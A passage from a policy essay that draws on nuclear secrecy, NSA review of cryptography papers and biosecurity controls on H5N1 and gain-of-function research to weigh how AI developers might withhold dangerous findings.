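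A researcher soon weakened the government's case by finding reports with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied bomb design as a hobby, had written a letter revealing much of what the government was trying to suppress, and a Madison newspaper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court decided whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the possibility that the government itself leaked the secret by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. At the least, its lawsuit signalled to other countries that his article was worth reading.

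SILEX is a method of using lasers to enrich uranium, which means increasing its share of uranium-235. The Australian company Silex Systems developed it with private money, some of it from an American enrichment company. In 2001 the US Energy Department classified parts of the method as Restricted Data, partly out of concern that a laser enrichment plant might be small enough to hide. American law alone could not have controlled research in Sydney, but the American and Australian governments had already agreed on how to handle the technology, and Australia imposed its own secrecy rules. Silex probably had little reason to resist, because it wanted to license the method and secrecy also kept the details from competitors.

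A developer that wants to break its promise would be in much the same position as *The Progressive*, because it might need nothing from the government. In the magazine's case, the most powerful secrecy law in the United States delayed publication by about six months.

A similar law for AI would also be difficult to write. The Atomic Energy Act can name weapons and a few rare materials, but dangerous and harmless AI systems often rely on the same training methods. A law covering "all data concerning the training of powerful AI" would therefore make much of computer science secret.

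### Nuclear secrets in the testing of AI models

The Act already affects AI developers that test whether their models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic has worked on such tests since February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the American nuclear arsenal. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and risks, says that Anthropic does not publish the results. To protect sensitive information, the agency gives even Anthropic only general guidance and high-level measurements.

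Anthropic has published some of the work that followed from the tests. In August 2025 it announced a filter, built with the agency, that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and reported that the filter was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. Outsiders can therefore learn that the safeguard exists and roughly how well it works, but they can't check the underlying evaluations.

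This is a working example of external control over an AI developer's findings, but it relies on the government already holding the secrets. The secrets of AI training belong to the developers, and no comparable agency holds them. A model could also produce a weapon design it had never been shown. The Act's definition of Restricted Data does not require a human author, so the design might be secret as soon as the model produced it, and the developer might lack the expertise or clearance to recognise it. No court has considered the question.

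### Which conditions AI shares

The physicists of 1940 had several advantages that AI developers have only in part.

| What helped in 1940 | The position in AI |
|---|---|
| Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office | Developers can publish on their own websites, and anyone can post a paper or code |
| Few groups could perform the decisive experiments | Few companies can train the most capable models, but many people can run or adapt published ones |
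| War had given scientists a common enemy | Developers are commercial rivals, and governments disagree about the danger |
| A bomb required uranium and large factories | Training requires scarce chips, but copying finished weights does not |
| Most physicists moved into secret war work | Researchers change employers and take methods with them |

The war was probably the main reason physicists changed their minds about restricting publication. As France was collapsing, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt that the country was practically at war. New technical evidence does not fully explain the change, because the same people had known about the danger of fission for more than a year. If an AI developer waits for its competitors to feel a similar urgency, the dangerous method may become public first.

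Scarce materials also helped, by making published knowledge less useful. A reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium or enriched uranium to build a weapon. The scarcity of advanced chips similarly limits what someone can do after reading about a training method, but it offers much less protection once a developer releases a model's weights.

Breit's treatment of credit would be the easiest part to copy. A journal or conference could accept a sensitive AI paper, record the date and hold the paper until reviewers thought it safe to publish. That would reassure a researcher who fears losing credit for a discovery to a rival, but it would not help one who is looking for a job this year without a published paper. Szilard's proposal to pay young physicists for their silence addressed that problem, and a developer could do the same by counting withheld work toward promotion and pay. An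 outside reviewer who had read the paper could also vouch for its quality to another employer without revealing the method.

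## Did review by the National Security Agency work in cryptography?

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish encryption methods that the agency wanted to keep secret. The NSA faced much the same problem as the physicists of 1940, but in peacetime and without a law like the Atomic Energy Act. After trying patent law and pressure on research grants, it settled in 1981 for a voluntary review of papers before publication. Researchers cooperated for some years, but the review changed very few papers and did not stop the methods from spreading.

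### What the researchers had found

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the secret number that controls how a cipher scrambles text. A government could send keys by courier, but that was impractical for banks and companies whose computers had to communicate with strangers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two parties to agree on a key even if someone was tapping their line.

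The two parties openly choose a prime number p and another number g. One of them picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of gᵃ after division by p. The other picks a secret number b and sends the remainder of gᵇ. Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret, and both arrive at the same key:

(gᵇ)ᵃ mod p = (gᵃ)ᵇ mod p.

With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, they send each other 8 and 19, and both compute the key 2. An eavesdropper sees everything except a, b and the key. Working out a or b is easy with numbers this small, but in 1976 nobody knew a practical way to do it when p had hundreds of digits.

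The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not seen any secret material. But it still "regarded the technique as classified", according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes. British government mathematicians had secretly found the same method a few years earlier. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a practical cipher whose encryption key can be public. They received 7,000 requests for their report.

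### A letter about arms exports

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers, to warn that its articles on encryption might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The regulations treated encryption devices and technical data about them as weapons that needed an export licence. On a broad reading, even a talk at an open conference could count as an export. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters at the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

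Hellman was due to present joint work with two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, at a symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but warned that if a court convicted Hellman, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised against letting the students speak, because a long court case would be harder on a new PhD than on a tenured professor. Hellman gave the talks while the students stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

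Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which subjects he should avoid, and its staff would not tell him. A researcher who wanted to cooperate therefore couldn't know what to withhold. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if a government refused to list the methods it considered dangerous on the grounds that the list itself would be informative.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The agency had clearer legal authority over researchers who applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office screens applications and shows sensitive ones to defence agencies. The Patent Office explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it must issue a secrecy order if the head of an agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security".

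The order blocks the patent and bars anyone who knows about the invention, including the inventor, from disclosing it. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes the penalties as fines, imprisonment and loss of the patent. In peacetime an order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it. Inventors can petition for its removal and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, although they may not know why the government objected. The current list of sensitive subjects is secret, but the 1971 list included solar generators and inflatable boats.

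Most secrecy orders cover work by the government or its contractors. According to Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 orders were in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The government had imposed 356 of them that year, two at the NSA's request. According to the video *Your patent sucks*, the total had reached 6,543 in fiscal 2025, when the government imposed 18 new orders on private inventors.

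In April 1978, the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, not to disclose how his device for protecting computer data worked. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he did. But his department might already have sent copies of his technical report to people who asked for it, and Davida worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it. At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and his colleagues received a similar order for a cheap device that scrambled telephone and radio conversations. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

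Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, blamed Davida's order on a mid-level employee and said the material had already been public. The Nicolai order was his own decision. His reviewers had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" when in doubt. He then required a board of senior staff to approve any future request. By 1980, the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Inman also noted that the dispute had given the scrambler free publicity, since customers could assume that a device the NSA wanted to suppress must be good.

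Patent secrecy has a large gap, because it applies only to people who seek patents. Inman said that if Davida had simply published in a journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". A researcher who seeks a patent can therefore face prison for disclosing an idea that they could have published without that risk. US export rules also encourage publication, by exempting published technology. Nestor argues that changes to patent law in 2013 made secrecy orders less effective by widening the exceptions that let inventors disclose an invention before applying for a patent.

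### Pressure through research grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded much of the academic research on cryptography. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over the whole field. NSF lawyers had looked into a similar claim two years earlier and found no law to support it. The foundation agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals but refused to accept secret reviews. Fred Weingarten, the NSF official at the meeting, described these as reviews of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why".

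The NSA could review a proposal and still miss its importance. It approved a funding application from Rivest, who later used the money to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the application's wording was so general that the reviewers "did not spot the threat". A reviewer of AI proposals could make the same mistake, since researchers seldom know at the start which line of work will succeed.

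In August 1980, the NSF told Adleman it would not fund parts of his new proposal, citing an "interagency matter". Inman called Adleman the next day to offer NSA money instead. Adleman did not want it, because he feared the agency would try to classify his results and cut off his funds if he refused.

Inman told *Science* that the agency only wanted to start paying for such research. But *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two letters Inman sent to the NSF about Adleman's and Rivest's proposals. The agency had concluded that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security, so Adleman's fear was reasonable.

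The NSF did fund Adleman that December, on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while the government decided whether to classify them. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF agreed on different terms.

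### How the voluntary review worked

Inman had asked an internal panel how to control publication, and it gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law or persuade researchers and companies to cooperate. He first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one. He then turned to persuasion, and the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group.

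The group had nine members, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. They did not seek security clearances, so they could not examine the agency's evidence of harm. In May 1980 they voted 7 to 1 to design a system of restraint before deciding whether it was desirable. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary, and recommended a voluntary trial with the following steps.

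1. The NSA would consult the relevant technical societies and decide which subjects the review covered.
2. It would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
3. It would return each manuscript promptly. It could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the president's science adviser the other three.
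5. The author and the journal could still publish whatever they wanted.

The appeal was fairer than the one in Stanford's artificial-heart contract, where the official who had blocked a paper also ruled on the complaint. By 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, and the authors and the agency settled both cases. Cryptographers were then publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so the agency was seeing a substantial share of the field's papers.

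Davida wrote a minority report against any restraint. He argued that nobody could separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge useful in real systems. At a congressional hearing he had pointed out that microprocessors could turn almost abstract ideas into working machines overnight. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would use the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. Compulsory review never came, but his first objection was sound, since the Diffie–Hellman method is both number theory and a complete set of instructions for agreeing on a secret key.

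The agency's case was stronger than its clumsy early efforts suggest. Inman argued that published research could alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their codes, help them choose better ones, and reveal principles that American machines relied on. Such machines stay in service for decades. In 1982 the United States still used some equipment from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems to last until 2030. But Inman could not show the public any examples of harm, so researchers had to take his word.

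The NSA was not satisfied with the scheme either. Journals sent papers to their own referees while the agency was still reading them, so NSA officials feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would get out before they could object.

### What the review changed

Accounts differ on whether the scheme ended. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect. It also reports that the NSA had requested only a few changes and that the review had no apparent lasting effect on academic research. Both accounts could be true if the procedure formally remained in effect after most authors had stopped using it.

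In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Merkle, who had moved there. The paper described two ciphers he had designed, Khufu and Khafre, which ran quickly on ordinary computers. Xerox, a large government contractor, had submitted the paper for review and agreed to the request. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who campaigned against controls on encryption, and Gilmore posted it to an internet discussion group that July. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, soon published attacks on Khafre, so publication also helped users learn about its weaknesses.

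IBM kept a more important secret for much longer. Its researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES). The method breaks a cipher by comparing how it scrambles pairs of slightly different messages. IBM strengthened DES against the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, did not publish it. The secret lasted until Biham and Shamir found the method independently and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

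The scheme's requests seem to have influenced companies most. Xerox had government contracts to protect and IBM needed export licences, but a tenured professor needed neither, much as *The Progressive* needed nothing from the Energy Department. IBM also told few people about its discovery, whereas Xerox had let copies of Merkle's paper leave the company. An AI developer that wants its promise to hold should therefore send a sensitive paper to the security reviewer before sharing it with anyone else.

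The scheme did not reach foreign researchers, so even perfect compliance by Americans could not have kept cryptography secret for long. In January 1987, the US Army obtained a secrecy order on a method of proving identity that Shamir and two colleagues had invented in Israel. They had already presented it at conferences, and the Patent Office withdrew the order within days. In 2000, the US government chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, to replace DES.

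### Source code and the Bernstein case

The arms regulations that Meyer had cited remained in force, although the Justice Department advised the White House in May 1978 that they were an unconstitutional prior restraint when applied to cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed. The department never published this opinion, which became public only when the House Committee on Government Operations put it on the record in 1980.

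Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper explaining it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and it told him that Snuffle was a munition. He sued in 1995. The department then said that it had not meant to restrict the paper, but it still required a licence for the code.

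In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal court in San Francisco held that source code is speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. She then ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it set no firm deadline for a decision, gave officials no clear standard and offered applicants no prompt review by a court. The government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, and Patel struck those down as well. A federal appeals court upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999, but later withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

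The larger panel never decided the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules so that people could post encryption source code online if they notified officials. Patel dismissed the rest of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules in the way Bernstein feared. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. These rulings would be more useful for challenging export controls on AI code than for challenging controls on weights.

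The threat of legal restrictions probably encouraged researchers to accept voluntary review in 1981, when Inman was still arguing publicly that the government had too little power over private cryptography. The threat was never very credible, since his bill had failed, and by 2000 it had mostly disappeared.

### Whether publication did harm

Inman later concluded that he had overestimated the danger. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users adopted the new ciphers much more slowly than he had expected, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it had projected. Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. He cited the theft of F-35 fighter jet designs as an example of the damage weak civilian security can do.

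This is good evidence because Inman was admitting a mistake, but it is incomplete. The agency does not disclose which messages it failed to read, and people who relied on weak ciphers in the 1980s may use strong ones now. The benefits of publication are easier to see. Public-key methods came to protect online payments, software updates and private messages. Researchers could also test published ciphers and discard the weak ones.

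Some people saw these benefits at the time. In 1977 Hellman told Stanford's lawyer that inadequate commercial cryptography itself threatened national security. A 1981 study for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, criticised a policy that treated civilian cryptography as the opponent of national security, and warned that vulnerable civilian networks might increasingly endanger the country. Hellman later regretted how he had made his decision. He said he would still have done most of what he did, but that he had thought about his own influence when he should have asked what was right.

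### A reviewer with a stake in the answer

The NSA knew more about cryptography than any other reviewer could have, but it also had a conflict of interest. It wanted American communications to be safe, but it could read foreign messages more easily when good ciphers were scarce. The design of DES shows how it resolved that conflict. The agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the cipher's key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made DES 256 times easier to search than the 64-bit version. In 1979 Inman publicly called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At the same speed, the search would have taken about 13 minutes with 48 bits and about 20 months with 64.

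A security agency that reviewed AI research might have similar motives, and the harm from publication would affect it more directly than the benefit to hospitals or software companies. The Study Group's appeal committee offers a partial remedy, because the NSA appointed only a minority of its members. A similar committee for AI could reserve some of the other seats for representatives of the people likely to use a published method, and give every member access to the secret evidence.

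Anyone who read about the Diffie–Hellman method could use it on an ordinary computer. Published model weights are similarly easy to copy, although using a published training method still requires scarce chips. Commercial demand for AI is also far greater than it was for cryptography in 1981, and Inman blamed growing demand for the collapse of his scheme.

A strong cipher is mainly a defensive tool, so the NSA's mistaken forecast about cryptography does not show that publishing a method for building a dangerous AI system would turn out equally well.

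Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the scheme, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, few troublesome papers and an expert agency ready to read them. AI research as a whole is much too large for such review. The few companies that train the most capable models would be easier to review, and a reviewer would have leverage over them because they have government contracts and export licences to lose, as Xerox and IBM did. But the reviewer would have little leverage over a researcher who left one of these companies for a university or a foreign laboratory.

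## Have funders, review boards and journals held back dangerous biology?

Biologists have agreed several times since 1974 to hold back dangerous work, and they have mostly kept their word. But most of these agreements stopped experiments rather than publication. Once a dangerous experiment was finished, advisory boards and journals rarely kept the results out of print for more than a few months. Funders have had the most influence because they can withdraw money from scientists who break the rules, but they have little influence over scientists who can find money elsewhere.

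### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had considered the risks. The first kind added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that did not naturally carry them, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

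Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Still, Berg's request succeeded where Leo Szilard's had failed in 1939, probably in part because of who signed it. Szilard was an outsider, whereas Berg's co-signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique and stood to lose the most credit by waiting. Berg had already postponed a risky experiment of his own. He also asked for less than Szilard had, since scientists could still publish whatever they had found.

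About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with graded precautions, under which riskier experiments had to use more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The pause had lasted seven months, and scientists had known from the start that the meeting would end it.

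The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. An institution that ignored them could lose its grants. In 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Italy and Israel without his university's approval. As a result, he lost several grants and resigned as head of his division, even though he had done the work abroad.

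The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Congress considered bills to extend them to everyone but passed none, and the NIH could only invite companies to comply. Many did, partly to avoid legislation. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it.

The NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978 as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than scientists had feared. Compliance is still a condition of NIH support. In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover a much wider range of biological hazards but still apply only to institutions with NIH funding, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

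### Two bird flu papers

The hardest test of restraint on publication began in 2011. The H5N1 strain of bird flu seldom infected people and did not spread easily between them, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each produced a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

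The NIH had paid for both studies. It consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government on research with both beneficial and harmful uses. In late November the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let a reader repeat the work. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December.

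The board could not enforce its advice, but the journals held off publishing, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports, and the NIH supported the recommendation. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop experiments on making H5N1 more transmissible, though they still wanted the two papers published. They intended to wait 60 days, but the pause lasted until January 2013, when they declared it over only for countries whose governments had settled on safety rules.

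In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people in Geneva, including the authors and representatives of the journals and of flu laboratories from several countries. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision.

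The board still saw a risk of misuse, but said the new information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation", in a statement that MDedge quotes. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it, although many readers of the early reports had assumed they did. Kawaoka told the board that viruses already circulating in nature needed very few changes to spread this way, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Laboratories monitoring bird flu could therefore use the list of mutations as a warning sign. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, announced that the government agreed.

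More than science influenced the reversal. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to the NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. The NIH had funded the experiments, appointed the board's staff and arranged the meeting, so it had an interest in a verdict that the research was worth doing. The verdict may still have been right, but the NIH had the same kind of conflict of interest as the National Security Agency had when it reviewed cryptography.

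Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials told him that sending the revised paper to *Science*, an American journal, was an export of sensitive technology under European Union rules, and that he could go to prison for doing so without a licence. He at first said he would send it anyway, but then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence within days, on 27 April 2012.

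Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that it had never needed an export license to publish Fouchier's work. European rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but in 2013 a Dutch court held that neither exemption applied, partly because the work had a practical aim. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the question remains open. Unlike the American board, the Dutch government could legally veto a finished paper, but it chose not to.

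*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The board's advice had delayed them by about five and seven months, respectively.

### Why redaction failed

*Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to remove a few pages from each paper, on condition that the US government set up a way to share the missing parts, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The compromise seemed sensible because the public would still learn that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and people who needed the details could ask for them. However, the government never set up a way to share them.

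One difficulty was deciding who should receive the details. Flu laboratories and health ministries in many countries had reason to want them, especially in countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt, where people were catching the virus. Someone would have had to judge which of their staff to trust, and those countries might have stopped sharing virus samples if an American official had turned them down. The details would probably also have leaked, because several hundred people in dozens of institutions would have known them. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and reviewers and editors had read both manuscripts in full.

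American law also made it awkward to publish part of the research and share the rest selectively. Under NSDD-189, fundamental research is either classified or unrestricted. Anyone may be able to obtain papers held by a federal agency through a freedom-of-information request, unless an exemption applies. Because the authors would have accepted limits on publication, sending the withheld pages to a laboratory abroad might have required an export licence. The choice therefore narrowed to publishing everything or nothing, and most of the board preferred to publish.

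An AI developer that promises to publish a redacted paper could face the same problem if it hasn't arranged in advance who will hold the withheld material. Once the paper is ready, the authors, the journal and other researchers all want it to appear, and none of them will wait as long as it takes to set up a vetting system.

### What journals turn away

Journal editors had promised nearly a decade earlier to do this kind of screening. After the anthrax letters of 2001, editors and scientists met in Washington in January 2003. The following month, *Science*, *Nature*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and the journals of the American Society for Microbiology published a joint statement. The editors accepted that they might sometimes conclude that a paper would do more harm than good, and said that the authors should then change it or the journal should refuse it.

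Journal editors have seldom judged a paper too dangerous to publish, and public examples of an outright refusal are rare. The American Society for Microbiology's journals received about 14,000 manuscripts in 2002 and gave only two of them further review on security grounds. David Resnik and two colleagues surveyed biomedical journals for a study published in 2011. Of the 155 that replied, fewer than 8% had a written policy on papers that could be misused, and about 6% of the editors said they had dealt with such a paper in the previous five years. These figures leave out anything authors removed before submitting, and they don't show whether the field produces little dangerous work or editors fail to notice it.

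Governments have also failed to persuade editors. In 2005 the Department of Health and Human Services asked PNAS not to publish a mathematical study by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of how many people a terrorist could poison by putting botulinum toxin into the milk supply. The editors delayed the paper for about a month while they met officials, then published it because they thought the important facts were already public and the paper would help the dairy industry protect itself.

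When one journal refuses a paper, another may publish it. In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a virus related to smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to develop a vaccine, paid for the work. Critics thought a published account would help someone recreate smallpox. *Science* and *Nature Communications* turned the paper down, though not necessarily because of the danger. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after its own committee on dual-use research had approved it. The American funding rules did not apply because the team worked in Canada on private money, and each journal made its decision separately.

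Journals have less power over AI developers than over biologists. Biologists usually need journal publications to win a job or a grant, but an AI laboratory is often well known enough that people will read whatever it releases.

### A toxin without an antitoxin

The clearest case of a journal and researchers withholding a specific finding involves botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known and the cause of botulism, a paralysing illness. In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a sick infant appeared to make a new, eighth type of the toxin. None of the standard antitoxins seemed to work well against it. After consulting several federal agencies, the researchers kept the toxin's gene sequence out of the public database where biologists normally deposit such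 data, and said they would release it once there was a treatment.

This trigger is better than most because it depends on something other scientists can test and, once met, removes the reason for secrecy. It ends a restriction, whereas the trigger in an AI developer's promise starts one, but the developer will also need a condition for ending the restriction.

Government scientists who later obtained the bacteria found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it. The sequence was public by 2015. The danger was smaller than it first appeared, and secrecy may have delayed that finding, because other laboratories could not check the claim without the sequence or the bacteria. An AI developer that withholds a finding because it seems dangerous could make the same mistake, and would have less reason to correct it if the finding also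 had commercial value. A promise to withhold findings should therefore require the developer to give at least one outside group enough access to test whether the danger is real.

### American policy since the bird flu papers

The US government responded to the bird flu dispute by trying to catch such research before anyone carried it out.

| Date | What the government did | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Told agencies to review seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous germs and toxins | Research the government paid for |
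| September 2014 | Told institutions to look for such experiments themselves | Institutions with federal life-science funding |
| October 2014 | Paused funding for some work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Federally funded projects, until December 2017 |
| December 2017 | Set up a department-level review of work on potential pandemic germs | Projects that a health agency referred |
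| May 2024 | Combined and widened the earlier rules, with effect from May 2025 | Institutions with federal life-science funding |
| May 2025 | Ordered a new pause and a replacement policy | Federally funded projects |
| July 2026 | Banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" | Federally funded projects, with reporting duties for other work at the same institutions |

Under the 2017 system, a project reached the review panel only if the agency that wanted to fund it decided that it qualified. The agency was badly placed to judge that because it had already chosen the project. The panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the officials involved. The small number of referrals could also mean that little research was dangerous enough to qualify.

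The 2024 policy hardly had a chance to work. Universities spent a year preparing for it, and on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied biosafety staff's views of the policy, say the government introduced it and then quickly rescinded it. Trump's order set a 120-day deadline for the replacement, which arrived more than ten months late. Meanwhile, the NIH cut off or suspended projects that might meet the order's definition of dangerous research. By September 2026, 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

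The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July. It drops the list of named germs and defines dangerous research by its results. These include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it to resist treatment or evade immunity, and recreating an extinct one. The result must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Those consequences can include an information hazard, so officials could refuse to fund a project partly because of what a reader would learn from it.

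Research that might produce one of these results goes to a single government review body, which should normally advise the funding agency within 90 days. This corrects the main fault of the 2017 system. Scientists must state in writing whether their projects qualify, and funding agencies must check those statements. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project does not qualify.

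A university that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. One that receives $200 million a year could therefore lose $1 billion. Scientists must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets a private person who learns that somebody has lied to obtain federal money sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what the court awards, usually 15 to 30%. A laboratory technician could thus have the right and a financial reason to enforce the policy when officials would rather not. None of the private contracts or agreements with AI developers described earlier is known to offer staff anything similar.

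The rules on publication are much vaguer. Under the U.S. Government policy, research institutions must avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security or the safety and security of research. But the policy does not define such information or set a general procedure for checking manuscripts. A scientist's plan for reducing risk may include telling a journal about the work before submitting the manuscript. If the plan is part of the funding terms, breaking it can bring the usual penalties. The policy places no duty on journals and only suggests that they consider reviewing such papers more closely. The duty on institutions is a vague funding condition that restricts speech, so a university could challenge it as Stanford challenged its artificial-heart contract. The conditions that restrict experiments are less open to such a challenge.

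Scientists have criticised the policy as vague. Huxiu reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter control, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology fears that it will stop work needed to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

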